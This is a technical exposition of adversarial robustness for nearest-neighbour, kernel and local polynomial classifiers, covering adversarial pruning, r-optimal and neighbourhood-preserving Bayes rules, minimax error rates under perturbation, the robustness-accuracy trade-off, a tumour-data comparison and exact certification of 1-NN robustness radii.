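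This equality can fail with three classes. If three points with three different labels all conflict, the largest matching contains one conflict, but two points must be removed. Yang and colleagues note that finding the fewest points to remove becomes NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. A greedy method that repeatedly picks a remaining conflict and deletes both its points still produces the full gap, and it removes at most twice as many points as necessary.

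Besides the computational difficulty, with more than two classes a classifier that picks labels at random can do better than any classifier that gives each position one label. Suppose three equally likely inputs with different labels lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.9r. Perturbations can move any two of them to the same position, but not all three. A classifier that gives each position one label can therefore be correct under every perturbation for only one input, so its astuteness is at most 1/3. A classifier that picks at random between the two possible labels wherever two inputs can meet is right at least half the time on all three. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) recalls that with two classes, some classifier with a single fixed label at each position is always optimal, so randomness doesn't help.

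### The r-optimal classifier

The two methods also approach different limits. Where the data are dense, robust 1-NN becomes robust in regions where the Bayes rule is robust. That is a poor target if the Bayes rule itself is fragile. In the rapidly alternating example of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, it has an astuteness of 0, while a constant classifier has 1/2. The inputs there are spread evenly over [0, 1], and

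η(x) = 1/2 + ½ sin(4πx/r).

(The printed formula omits the factor ½, which is needed to keep η between 0 and 1.) For r = 0.1, the Bayes rule is still 82% accurate.

Adversarial pruning aims at the r-optimal classifier instead. To construct it, choose two regions S₁ and S₀ that are more than 2r apart and maximise

∫ over S₁ of η(x) dμ(x) + ∫ over S₀ of (1 − η(x)) dμ(x),

where μ is the distribution of the inputs. The classifier predicts 1 everywhere within r of S₁ and 0 everywhere within r of S₀. Yang and colleagues proved that its astuteness is the highest possible. The inputs at which a classifier robustly predicts 1 can't be closer than 2r to those at which it robustly predicts 0, so every classifier corresponds to some choice of regions. At r = 0 the r-optimal classifier is the Bayes rule. Pruning solves the same problem with the training points in place of the distribution.

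In the alternating example, the constant classifier is r-optimal because any change of prediction creates a strip of width 2r in which no point counts towards astuteness. This lowers astuteness by r, and placing the two ends of the strip carefully recovers at most 0.16r.

For the straight crossing, η(x) = 1/2 + (x − 1/2)/2, the Bayes rule has an astuteness of 0.625 − r − r²/2. This exceeds a constant classifier's 0.5 when r is below 0.118, and the r-optimal boundary then stays at 1/2. At larger r, a constant classifier is best, and pruning a large training set removes one class entirely.

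For small r, the boundary normally stays close to the Bayes boundary. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, proved that the regions of the two classifiers differ by a distance of at most order r if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and of order √r if it may have corners. They assume that inputs occur everywhere and that η crosses 1/2 at a nonzero slope. The best earlier bound was r^(1/(d+2)), where d is the dimension. Ignoring constants, for r = 0.01 and d = 10, the earlier bound is 0.68 and the √r bound is 0.1. The alternating example does not contradict the theorem, because η changes with r in that example, while the theorem's constants are for a fixed distribution.

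Morris and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a classifier fitted to data, provided that n is at least of order r^(−Cd) for a constant C between 1.5 and 3. With r = 0.1, this bound is between a thousand and a million training points in two dimensions, and at least 10¹⁵ in ten dimensions.

### What pruning guarantees

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that pruning makes k-NN and the kernel average r-consistent for every distribution, even one without a gap. The conditions are the same as for separated data: for k-NN, k/n tends to zero; for the kernel average, the bandwidth tends to zero and the kernel falls off fast enough, as the Gaussian and Laplace kernels do. The result again follows from uniform locality, now applied to the pruned training set. Even k = 1 is allowed, although any fixed k fails on noisy labels without pruning.

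The training points on which the r-optimal classifier is astute already have the required gap, so pruning to the largest separated subset keeps at least as many points. Remaining points with different labels are more than 2r apart, so a sufficiently local rule gives the right label everywhere within slightly less than r of each remaining point. A covering argument like the one for separated data shows that the rule performs about as well on new inputs as on the training points.

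Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested this on half-moons with added noise, pruning at r = 0.1 and attacking with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.09. As the training set grew, the astuteness of 1-NN approached 0.8 and that of the histogram rule approached 0.7. If the samples were large enough for the theorem to apply, no classifier can have astuteness much above 0.8 at radius 0.1. The histogram rule did better than the 0.5 it reached on noiseless half-moons, but pruning does not solve the problem of its empty cells.

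Yang and colleagues had earlier measured how much further an exact attack has to move an input after pruning. For 1-NN on nine two-class datasets, pruning increased the average distance by a factor of 1.19 to 4.69. Wang and colleagues' rule did equally well on four datasets and less well on the other five. Adding adversarial examples to the training set, a standard defence for neural networks, shortened the distance on eight of the nine.

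This measure overstates the benefit of heavy pruning because it averages only over inputs the classifier labels correctly. Lost accuracy therefore does not lower a method's score, and a classifier that always gave the same answer would have an infinite score. Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead counted errors under attack, and both pruned methods made more errors than a local polynomial classifier.

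Pruning also depends on a distance that distinguishes near points from far ones. If every feature is either 0 or 1, all distinct inputs are 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance, so pruning deletes either almost nothing or a whole class, depending on r.

### One radius for every input

Pruning requires choosing a single r that applies everywhere. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) illustrates the problem with four equally likely inputs in the plane. On the left, (−1, 0.9) has label 0 and (−1, 1.1) has label 1, a distance of 0.2. On the right, (1, 0.9) has label 0 and (1, 2) has label 1, a distance of 1.1.

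At r just under 0.1, a horizontal boundary at height 1 has perfect astuteness. It passes only 0.1 above the lower right input, where a better boundary would leave 0.55, but astuteness at that radius does not reflect the difference. At r = 0.5, the right pair is protected, but the left pair is too close together for both points to be protected. The best possible astuteness falls to 3/4, and pruning deletes one of the two left points, although both are correctly labelled. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri make the same objection using clusters with different spacing, where a radius that suits distant clusters is too large for close ones.

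One response is to keep a single radius but limit it according to the data. Chowdhury and Urner define the margin rate Φ(r) as the probability that an input lies within r of a place where the Bayes rule changes its prediction. If Φ(r) is at most ε, the r-optimal classifier's error rate exceeds the Bayes rule's by at most ε, and the Bayes rule's astuteness is within ε of the best possible. For the straight crossing, Φ(r) = 2r, so a tolerance of 2% allows a radius of 0.01. For some distributions with a gap, a slightly larger radius makes the r-optimal classifier and the Bayes rule disagree on half of all inputs.

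### The neighbourhood-preserving Bayes rule

The other response is to let the radius vary. In a 2021 sequel, *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri start from the Bayes rule and extend it to positions where no inputs occur. Let A₁ be the set of possible inputs with η at least 1/2 and A₀ the set with η below 1/2. The neighbourhood-preserving Bayes rule predicts 1 at x if

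dist(x, A₁) ≤ dist(x, A₀),

and 0 otherwise. It agrees with the Bayes rule on every input that can occur, so it has the same accuracy. In the gaps it puts the boundary halfway.

Each input x also has its own robustness region, which contains the positions closer to x than to any input where the Bayes rule predicts the other label or η is exactly 1/2. If the nearest such input is at distance D from x, the region contains every position less than D/2 from x. In the four-point example, D/2 is 0.1 for the left pair and 0.55 for the right pair.

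The rule's prediction is constant throughout each region, so its astuteness over these regions equals the accuracy of the Bayes rule. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also proved that no equally accurate classifier can have strictly larger regions around every input, though some classifiers have larger regions around some inputs and smaller regions around others.

Ordinary methods can approach this rule without pruning. A method counts as approaching it if its astuteness approaches the Bayes accuracy over regions slightly smaller than the full ones. A factor κ below 1 sets the size of these regions, which extend κD/(1 + κ) along a straight line towards the other class, or D/3 for κ = 0.5.

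For k-NN, it is enough that k/n tends to zero and k grows faster than log n. The second condition can't be relaxed. With inputs spread evenly over [0, 1] and η(x) = x, any k of order log n fails, because some regions extend to points where η is too close to 1/2 for that many neighbours to suffice.

A kernel average needs a kernel that falls off fast enough, as before, and a bandwidth that shrinks slowly. Besides the usual conditions for accuracy, the theorem requires

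n K(x/h) / log n → ∞ for every distance x.

For n = 1,000,000 and x = 1, h must therefore be well above 0.30 for the Gaussian kernel and 0.09 for the Laplace kernel. With a million times as much data, the Gaussian figure is still 0.20. By comparison, the best bandwidth for accuracy with β = 1 in one dimension is about 0.01 at n = 1,000,000.

This condition is meant for positions far from the data, where a narrow kernel gives most of its weight to the few closest training points, so their label noise does not average out. The condition is sufficient but probably much too strict. With a million points spread evenly over a unit interval and h = 0.05, a Gaussian kernel centred 0.5 beyond the end still gives most of its weight to about 2,500 points.

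Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested two kernels on artificial data made of overlaid circles, with 20% of the labels wrong. With an exponential kernel, astuteness approached the maximum of 0.8 for κ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A polynomial kernel became just as accurate, but its astuteness did not converge and was lower for larger κ. Each measurement used only three trials of 20 test points, which is enough to show the difference between the kernels but not how fast astuteness converges.

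### Radii taken from the training set

Nobody can compute the regions for real data, because they depend on where each class can occur. Chowdhury and Urner, who arrived at the same limiting rule independently, suggest a substitute. Around each training point, they draw a ball whose radius is half the distance to the nearest training point with a different label, so balls with different labels never overlap. They then replace each training point with random points from its ball, all with its label, and train on those.

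They proved that 1-NN trained this way still becomes perfectly accurate as n grows, as long as each input has only one possible label. The published version, *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022), has the same restriction. This matters in the six-point example, where the method fills the ball from 2.3 to 2.9 around the stray point at 2.6 with copies of that point's label, whereas the protected version of pruning would have deleted the point.

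Adaptive radii also give no guarantee against a particular adversary. In the four-point example, an adversary who can move inputs by 0.5 defeats the neighbourhood-preserving rule on both left-hand inputs, but defeats the r-optimal classifier on only one. With the alternating η, the rule matches the Bayes rule on [0, 1], so it is just as fragile at radius r. Where classes touch, the regions extend less far towards the boundary than the Bayes rule's robustness radius. For example, an input 0.02 from the boundary of the straight crossing has a robustness radius of 0.02, but its region reaches only 0.01 towards the boundary.

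## The lowest achievable error under smoothness, margin and worst-case perturbation

For smooth η, Zhang and colleagues determined, up to constant factors, how much error an attack must cause with a given number of training points, and how much would remain if the distribution were known exactly. The consistency theorems for nearest-neighbour and kernel rules, which describe what happens as the training set grows without limit, leave both questions open.

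### Splitting the error under attack

They compare a classifier under attack with the Bayes rule without one:

adversarial excess risk = adversarial risk at radius r − error rate of the Bayes rule.

Let E be the classifier's ordinary excess risk and B its boundary susceptibility, the probability that it gives both labels within distance r of a random input. For every classifier and every distribution,

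½(E + B) ≤ adversarial excess risk ≤ E + B.

The proof treats each input x separately. Let m = |η(x) − 1/2| be the probability margin at x, so that the Bayes rule errs at x with probability 1/2 − m.

- If the classifier gives a single label throughout the ball of radius r around x, the adversary can't change anything. The excess at x is 2m if that label differs from the Bayes rule's and zero otherwise, as it would be without an attack.
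- If both labels occur in the ball, the adversary can force an error whichever label is correct. The error probability is 1, so the excess is 1/2 + m. This input contributes 1 to B and at most 2m to E, so its share of E + B is between 1 and 1 + 2m. The excess is at most 1 and at least half of 1 + 2m, which is within the bounds.

Averaging over x gives the result. For the Bayes rule on the straight crossing with r = 0.05, E is zero and B is 0.1. The adversarial excess risk is 0.051, close to the lower bound, because labels near the boundary are nearly random and the Bayes rule gets about half of them wrong even without any perturbation. If η instead jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, the excess is 0.1, which equals the upper bound.

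*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), by an unrelated group, had split adversarial risk exactly into the ordinary error rate and the probability that an input is classified correctly but an allowed perturbation can change its predicted class. The second part depends on the labels, whereas boundary susceptibility depends only on the positions of the classifier's boundary and the inputs, which makes it easier to bound from above and below.

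### The minimax rate

The theorem assumes the strong density condition on the whole unit cube, and the adversary moves inputs by an ℓ2 distance of up to r without leaving the cube. η satisfies the margin condition with exponent α, and each coordinate has its own smoothness exponent. Zhang and colleagues asked how small a classifier can keep its adversarial excess risk on the least favourable distribution of this kind, which is called the minimax risk. Its order is

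n^(−β̄(1+α)/(2β̄+d)) + A(r),

where β̄ is the harmonic mean of the smoothness exponents. The first term is the familiar accuracy rate. The attack term A(r) depends on β, which here stands for the smallest of the exponents:

| Case | Attack term A(r) |
|---|---|
| αβ < 1 | r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) |
| αβ = 1 and β > 1 | r log(e/r) |
| αβ = 1 and β ≤ 1, or αβ > 1 | r |

For β = 1 and α = 1/2, the attack term is r^(3/4), or about 0.03 at r = 0.01 (all constants here and below are set to 1).

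The attack term depends only on the least smooth coordinate, because the adversary can choose the direction of the perturbation. For two coordinates with smoothness exponents 1 and 1/2, and α = 1/2, the statistical term is n^(−0.3) and the attack term is r^(1/2). Raising the larger exponent from 1 to 2 improves the statistical term to n^(−1/3) but does not change the attack term, which is 0.1 when r = 0.01.

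The attack term does not contain n. Zhang and colleagues proved that it has the same order even for the best possible classifier chosen with full knowledge of the distribution, so no amount of data removes it.

It does disappear if the benchmark is also evaluated under attack. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) compares a learning method with the best classifier in a fixed class under the same perturbations. In this setting, robust learning needs no more training points than ordinary learning in the worst case, up to a constant factor. The two results are compatible because this one concerns how much data is needed to find a robust classifier, while the earlier one also includes the errors that even the best robust classifier makes.

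Which term is larger depends on r and n. With β = 1 and α = 1/2 in one dimension, the terms are equal at r = n^(−2/3). For 10,000 training points that is 0.002, and any larger perturbation adds more error than the limited data does. In ten dimensions the terms are equal at r = n^(−1/6), or 0.22 with the same n. The statistical term alone is then 0.32, so the classifier is already poor without any perturbation.

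### Erase or keep

The lower bound comes from regions where the Bayes rule briefly changes its mind. Consider an interval that contains two stretches of width about h. On one, η is above 1/2 by about h^β, and on the other it is below 1/2 by the same amount. A classifier has two options:

- It can erase the change by giving the whole interval one label. It is then wrong about one of the stretches, which adds about h^β × h = h^(β+1) to its ordinary excess risk.
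- It can keep the change. There is then a boundary somewhere in the interval, and inputs within r of that boundary are susceptible, which costs about r.

Erasing a feature of width h adds h^(β+1) to the error, while keeping it adds r. The classifier therefore does better to erase narrow features and keep wide ones. The worst features for it are those where the two errors are equal, at h = r^(1/(β+1)).

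The margin condition limits how many such features there can be. Their margins are all at most about h^β, so together they can contain only a share h^(αβ) of the inputs, which allows about h^(αβ−1) intervals of width h. Each feature adds r to the error, so the total is r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)). With β = 1, α = 1/2 and r = 0.01, the hardest distribution has about three features of width 0.1, and each adds 0.01 to the error.

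The earlier zigzag is much easier than this case, since removing all its small teeth adds almost no error. The Bayes rule does badly there only because its boundary follows every tooth.

When αβ is above 1, the margin condition allows only a bounded number of crossings, and even one ordinary crossing adds about r to the error. The logarithm appears at αβ = 1 because one feature can fit at each of the widths 1, 1/2, 1/4, ..., down to r^(1/(β+1)). There are about log(1/r) of these widths, and each feature adds about r to the error.

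This works only for β above 1, where η can cross 1/2 at a definite slope even in a small feature, so few inputs there have η near 1/2. If β is at most 1, then in the hardest case |η − 1/2| grows like distance^β on both sides of each crossing. Each crossing then takes up a fixed share of the probability that the margin condition allows near η = 1/2, however narrow the feature is.

### Why robustness needs more smoothing

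Zhang and colleagues used a local polynomial classifier to show that the bound can be reached. The classifier divides the cube into boxes, fits a polynomial to the 0/1 labels in each box by least squares, and predicts 1 where the polynomial is at least 1/2. If the training points in a box do not determine the polynomial reliably, the classifier replaces it with the constant 1/2. Suppose all exponents equal β and each box has side h. With enough data, the polynomial is within about h^β of η, so the ordinary excess risk is at most of order h^(β(1+α)), by the same argument as for the accuracy rate.

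Counting boxes of side h gives an estimate of susceptibility. For β up to 1, the classifier's boundary can pass only through boxes where η is within about h^β of 1/2. These boxes hold a share h^(αβ) of the inputs, so there are about h^(αβ−d) of them. In each, the points within r of the boundary fill a volume of about r h^(d−1). The total is r h^(αβ−1), which for αβ below 1 grows as the boxes shrink, because smaller boxes reproduce smaller features of η and each feature adds boundary.

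The table shows the two costs for β = 1, α = 1/2 and r = 0.01, with unlimited data.

| Bandwidth h | Ordinary excess risk, h^1.5 | Susceptibility, 0.01/√h | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.058 | 0.063 |
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| 0.3 | 0.164 | 0.018 | 0.183 |

Setting the two costs equal gives h = r^(1/(β+1)), the same width as that of the hardest features. With limited data, the best bandwidth is of order

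max( n^(−1/(2β+d)), r^(1/(β+1)) ).

For small r, the usual bandwidth is large enough for robustness without extra smoothing. In two dimensions with β = 1 and 10,000 training points, the usual bandwidth is 0.1, and an adversary with r = 0.04 raises the bandwidth to 0.2. A k-NN neighbourhood of that size would contain about 400 neighbours instead of 100, although Zhang and colleagues proved their rate only for the local polynomial classifier.

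Because β is unknown in practice, ALPHA chooses the bandwidths by validation. It sets aside about n/log n of the training points and fits a classifier for each combination of bandwidths on a grid, with none smaller than r. It then keeps the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the held-out points under attack. It repeats this for several random splits and takes a majority vote. When αβ̄ is below d, this reaches the minimax rate without knowledge of α or β. The user still has to specify r.

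In a simulation with 400 training points and the flat crossing, selecting the bandwidth under attack gave a lower adversarial excess risk than ordinary validation, and the advantage grew with r. Ordinary accuracy fell only slightly. In another simulation, where η was rough in one coordinate and linear in the other, giving each coordinate its own bandwidth helped only at small radii.

### Perturbations fixed in advance

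For β up to 1, Xing and colleagues had earlier found a much smaller attack term, r^(β(1+α)). With β = 1, α = 1/2 and r = 0.01, the term is 0.001 instead of 0.03. Their adversary is weaker. Besides random noise, they studied an attack that moves x to the point within r where η is lowest if η(x) is above 1/2, and where η is highest otherwise. This attack uses the true η, but not the fitted classifier or the input's actual label.

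An adversary who doesn't know the label raises the error much less than one who does. On the straight crossing with r = 0.01, both can make the Bayes rule change its prediction at x = 0.505, where η is 0.5025. Without the label, the attack raises the error probability there only from 0.4975 to 0.5025. An adversary who sees the label attacks only when the prediction would otherwise be right, so the error probability becomes 1. The overall error rises by 0.0001 without the label and by 0.01 with it, even though both adversaries can change the prediction at exactly the same inputs.

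In general, the adversary can flip the prediction for a share of about r^(αβ) of the inputs, and under the weaker adversary each flip adds about r^β to the error. The product is Xing and colleagues' attack term. They proved that k-NN attains this rate with a suitable k, and that perturbations well below the usual bandwidth, n^(−1/(2β+d)), have almost no effect. With 10,000 training points in one dimension and β = 1, that threshold is 0.046, compared with 0.002 for the worst case at α = 1/2.

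By their formulas for smooth η, when the perturbation dominates the error, the informed attack does 2d times as much harm as random noise of the same length. For a 28 by 28 image, that is a factor of 1,568. Adding random noise to the training points does not change k-NN's error under small random perturbations, to leading order.

Xing and colleagues applied the same analysis to a fast substitute for k-NN, which relabels every training point by a k-NN vote and then runs 1-NN. At x, this rule gives the k-NN prediction for the training point nearest to x. This is like perturbing x by about n^(−1/d), which adds an error of order n^(−2/d). Above four dimensions, this error shrinks more slowly than the best rate for k-NN. With 10,000 training points in ten dimensions, n^(−2/d) is 0.16 and the best k-NN rate is 0.07.

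### When ordinary accuracy must stay optimal

The table of bandwidths already contains a trade-off, since a larger h lowers susceptibility and raises ordinary excess risk. Zhang and colleagues proved that every method faces it when β ≤ 1 and αβ < 1. They set a budget ε for the ordinary excess risk, which a method must meet on every distribution in the class, and found the lowest adversarial excess risk that the budget allows. The statistical term stays as before, and the attack term has three regimes:

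| Budget ε | Attack term | For β = 1, α = 1/2, r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to r^(β(1+α)) | r^(αβ) | 0.1, for ε up to 0.001 |
| In between | r ε^(−(1−αβ)/(β(1+α))) | 0.01 ε^(−1/3), which is 0.046 at ε = 0.01 |
| Above r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) | r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) | 0.032, for ε above 0.032 |

The proof reuses the erase-or-keep argument, with features just wide enough that erasing half of them would exceed the budget. A method that meets the budget must keep at least half of them, and each one it keeps adds about r to the attack term. If the budget is very tight, the method must keep features about as narrow as r itself, and the attack term reaches r^(αβ), which is the earlier bound on the Bayes rule's susceptibility. Requiring the best possible accuracy therefore raises the error under attack by a factor of about three at r = 0.01.

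In an example from Zhang and colleagues, d = β = 1, α = 1/2 and r = n^(−1/2), so r shrinks as the training set grows. The best ordinary excess risk is of order n^(−1/2). With no limit on ordinary excess risk, the best adversarial excess risk is of order n^(−3/8). Requiring the method to keep its ordinary excess risk at order n^(−1/2) raises this to order n^(−1/3). Both adversarial rates go to zero, and their ratio, n^(1/24), grows very slowly. It is about 1.5 for 10,000 training points and reaches 2 at about 17 million.

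A simulation with 3,000 training points and an η that crosses 1/2 several times showed the same three regimes. Adversarial excess risk was nearly flat for small budgets, fell over a middle range, and then levelled off. The simulation used the true η to pick the best of the fitted classifiers, which a real user could not do.

The theorem concerns the least favourable distribution, and many other distributions have no such conflict between accuracy and robustness. For the straight crossing, the same boundary is best for both at small radii. The conflict arises only when the distribution has features wide enough to affect accuracy and narrow enough to substantially increase error under attack.

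### Is the trade-off inherent?

The dispute over whether robustness must reduce ordinary accuracy began with neural networks. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reported that training networks on perturbed inputs improved ordinary accuracy when data were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, but reduced it when the full training set was available. The paper argued that such a loss can be unavoidable and proved this for an example distribution.

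In one example, the label is −1 or +1. One strong feature equals the label with probability p, say 0.95. Each of d weak features is Gaussian with variance 1 and mean m times the label. If m is 3/√d, the sign of the average weak feature gives the label with 99.9% accuracy. However, an adversary who can change every feature by 2m can shift all the weak features to the distribution of the other class.

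Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with error rate δ on unperturbed inputs has an accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) under this attack, where p is the probability that the strong feature agrees with the label. For δ = 0.01 and p = 0.95, the bound is 19%. In this case the strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, and a classifier with 99% accuracy must get at least 80% of those right, which requires it to use the weak features. The attack can take an input whose strong feature is correct and shift its weak features to the other class. The result looks exactly like an unperturbed input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong, so the classifier usually gives it the other label. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has an accuracy of 95% with or without the attack.

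Yang and colleagues replied that robustness and accuracy are not inherently in conflict, because r-separated data always allow a classifier with astuteness 1 and the image datasets they measured are separated. The distribution in the counterexample is not separated, since Gaussian features can take any value. They also noted that the theorem requires an adversary who can cover the full distance 2m between the class means.

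The second objection seems stronger. Even if the weak features always equalled their means, so that a gap of 2m separated the classes, no classifier using them could be safe against perturbations larger than m. A smaller radius also removes the conflict without any gap, because although the classes overlap in principle, almost no inputs lie where the overlap matters. With 10,000 weak features and m = 0.1, the sign of their average still gives the right class more than 99.999% of the time after every feature has moved by 0.05 in the worst direction.

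The bound of Tsipras and colleagues holds for every classifier, so using a more flexible one would not help in the counterexample. Morris and colleagues, however, describe the counterexample as a result about linear classifiers and cite Nakkiran's argument that trade-offs come from classes of classifiers that are too simple.

The theorems of Yang and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues are also compatible, because they make opposite assumptions about whether inputs occur near the boundary. Zhang and colleagues assume that inputs occur everywhere in the cube and that η is continuous. If η takes values on both sides of 1/2, some inputs must lie arbitrarily close to the crossing, and every classifier that uses both labels has a susceptibility of at least order r. Yang and colleagues assume r-separated data, so the boundary can run through an empty gap. The ordinary excess risk, the susceptibility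 and the attack term are then all zero.

Clean labels are not enough without the gap. The 2019 paper that split adversarial risk into two parts gives a version of the alternating example in which η is always 0 or 1. Every input then determines its label, but the Bayes rule still fails on every input under attack.

Real data may lie between these assumptions. If some boundary separates the classes correctly but a share q of the inputs lies within r of it, then by the risk decomposition the adversarial excess risk is between q/2 and q. The distances measured for CIFAR-10 suggest that q could be very small at the usual radius.

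Experiments by Yang and colleagues in 2020 suggest that the main difficulty was learning such a boundary from the training images. A CIFAR-10 network trained on perturbed images correctly classified about 93% of training images under attack, but only 44% of test images. On SVHN, dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of a network during training, improved both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. For one training method, the first rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and the second from 54.4% to 62.4%. The networks trained without dropout had therefore not reached a point where one accuracy could rise only if the other fell.

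Morris and colleagues' bound on how far the r-optimal boundary can move applies to a third kind of data, where inputs occur everywhere but α = 1, so the trade-off theorem does not apply. When the Bayes boundary is smooth, their bound implies that the r-optimal classifier and the Bayes rule disagree on a fraction of inputs of order r. Each of these inputs has a margin of at most order r, so robustness lowers ordinary accuracy by only about r², or 0.0001 at r = 0.01.

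### A test on tumour measurements

Medical measurements are a more natural setting than images for a theory in which classes overlap. Zhang and colleagues tested ALPHA on breast-tumour data from 569 cases, 357 benign and 212 malignant, using mean texture, worst area and worst smoothness as features. They compared it with adversarial pruning followed by k-NN, the robust 1-NN rule of Wang and colleagues, and two neural networks. They trained one network on perturbed inputs and the other with TRADES, a method from the 2019 paper that penalises differences between the predictions at an input and at its perturbed version.

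They split the data 100 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing. They configured every method for an attack radius of 0.08 on the rank scale described earlier. The table gives the test error averaged over 17 attack radii from 0 to 0.08. The last column gives this error as the number of misclassified tumours in a test set of 114.

| Method | Mean test error | Tumours misclassified |
|---|---|---|
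| ALPHA | 0.0635 | 7.2 |
| Network trained on perturbed inputs | 0.0679 | 7.7 |
| Network trained with TRADES | 0.0701 | 8.0 |
| Adversarial pruning with k-NN | 0.0892 | 10.2 |
| Robust 1-NN | 0.0961 | 11.0 |

ALPHA's lead is less than one tumour per test set over the networks and three or four over the nearest-neighbour methods. The standard errors are about 0.002, but they measure variation between random splits of the same 569 cases, so they understate the uncertainty about new patients. The data also have only three features. Local polynomials need enough training points in every box, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of features, so the result is weak evidence about problems with dozens of features.

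Both nearest-neighbour methods made more errors than the other three at every radius, including 0.08, the radius they were pruned for. Pruning for 0.08 gives up accuracy at smaller radii, which could raise their average error, but this does not fully explain their worse results. In simulations with 200 to 600 training points, where η was rough in one of two coordinates, ALPHA again had the lowest adversarial risk at small and moderate radii. Its advantage largely disappeared at larger radii.

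## Computing how far an input is from a changed nearest-neighbour label

Attacks give only an upper estimate of astuteness, but nearest-neighbour rules often allow a more reliable one. With Euclidean distance, the 1-NN decision boundary consists of flat pieces, so an algorithm can compute an input's robustness radius exactly.

### From the triangle inequality to the bisector

The cheapest certificate needs only two distances. Let d_same be the distance from x to the nearest training point with the predicted label, and d_other the distance to the nearest training point with any other label. By the triangle inequality, as in the proof for r-separated classes, a move of length a changes each distance by at most a, so the 1-NN prediction cannot change while a is below

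(d_other − d_same) / 2.

The adversary's limit has to use the same distance as the classifier.

Suppose x is at the origin, a training point with the predicted label is at (1, 0) and one with the other label is at (0, 3). The certificate is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. It is too cautious, because no single move goes directly away from (1, 0) and directly towards (0, 3). The prediction actually changes at the bisector, the flat surface of positions equally far from both training points. If D is the distance between the two training points, the distance from x to the bisector is

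(d_other² − d_same²) / (2D),

which here is 8/(2√10), or about 1.26. The closest position on the bisector is (−0.4, 1.2).

The bisector distance equals the triangle certificate multiplied by (d_other + d_same)/D. This factor is at least 1, and equals 1 only when x lies on the line segment between the two training points. It is large when the training points are close together and x is far from both. In the earlier five-point example, an input at 9 has its nearest training points at 8 (label 1) and 7 (label 0). The triangle certificate is 0.5, but the prediction changes only at 7.5, which is 1.5 away.

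The input change can also be measured in a different norm from the one the classifier uses to compare points. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the bisector formula for a Euclidean classifier in this case. For ℓ∞ changes, D becomes the sum of the absolute coordinate differences between the two training points. In the example that sum is 4, so the ℓ∞ distance to the bisector is 8/(2 × 4) = 1.

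### One quadratic program per opposite training point

With more training points, getting past one bisector may not be enough. The adversary has to bring the input closer to some training point x_j with another label than to every training point x_i with the predicted label. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, look for the shortest move δ that does this for a given x_j:

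‖x + δ − x_j‖² ≤ ‖x + δ − x_i‖² for every x_i with the predicted label.

The term ‖δ‖² appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves linear constraints:

δ · (x_j − x_i) ≥ ( ‖x − x_j‖² − ‖x − x_i‖² ) / 2.

Minimising a squared length under linear constraints is a convex quadratic program, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. Solving one program for each x_j and taking the shortest move gives the exact robustness radius. If changes are measured in the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm, minimising their size under the same constraints is a linear program, also solvable in polynomial time.

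The cancellation depends on the classifier using Euclidean distance. Voráček and Hein studied other distances for inputs in the unit cube. If the classifier uses ℓ∞ distance, finding the exact radius is NP-hard whether the change is measured in ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. If the classifier uses ℓ1 distance, the problem is NP-hard for changes measured in ℓ1 or ℓ2 but solvable in polynomial time for changes measured in ℓ∞.

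In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) proved a similar worst-case hardness result for inputs made of zeros and ones, where distance is the number of features that differ. They still solved real examples with general-purpose solvers, which took under two minutes for 1-NN on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of training points. In one example with black-and-white images of the digits 4 and 9, the smallest change that made the classifier label a particular 4 as a 9 altered 13 of the 784 pixels.

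### Bounds from both sides

Solving every quadratic program exactly is slow, but partial solutions can still bound the robustness radius. Any δ that satisfies all the constraints for one x_j is a successful attack, so its length is an upper bound. Lower bounds come from the dual problem, which gives each constraint a weight λ_i of zero or more.

To see why, write each constraint as δ · a_i ≥ c_i. Adding the constraints together with their weights gives δ · v ≥ Σ λ_i c_i, where v = Σ λ_i a_i. Since δ · v is at most the length of δ times the length of v,

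‖δ‖ ≥ Σ λ_i c_i / ‖v‖.

Any choice of weights gives a lower bound on the length of a move that satisfies the constraints, and the best choice gives a bound equal to the length of the shortest such move.

Add a third training point to the example, at (−1, 0), with the predicted label. The two constraints are now δ · (−1, 3) ≥ 4 and δ · (1, 3) ≥ 4. Three choices of weights give these bounds:

| Weight on (1, 0) | Weight on (−1, 0) | Lower bound |
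|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.33 |

Moving the input straight up by 4/3 (about 1.33) satisfies both constraints, so this distance is the exact radius. If all the weight is on one constraint, the bound is the distance to that constraint's bisector.

An attack needs only one x_j, but a certificate needs a lower bound for every x_j, and the smallest of these bounds is the certified distance. Wang, Liu and colleagues compute a certificate quickly by using only one bisector for each x_j, the one farthest from the input.

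The same bounds speed up the exact calculation. The algorithm starts with the closest training points that have other labels and skips any x_j whose lower bound exceeds the length of the shortest attack found so far. On MNIST, this reduced the number of quadratic programs per test image from about 54,000 to an average of 2.5. On average, only about 50 of the thousands of constraints hold with equality at the solution, so a solver that adjusts one weight at a time finishes quickly.

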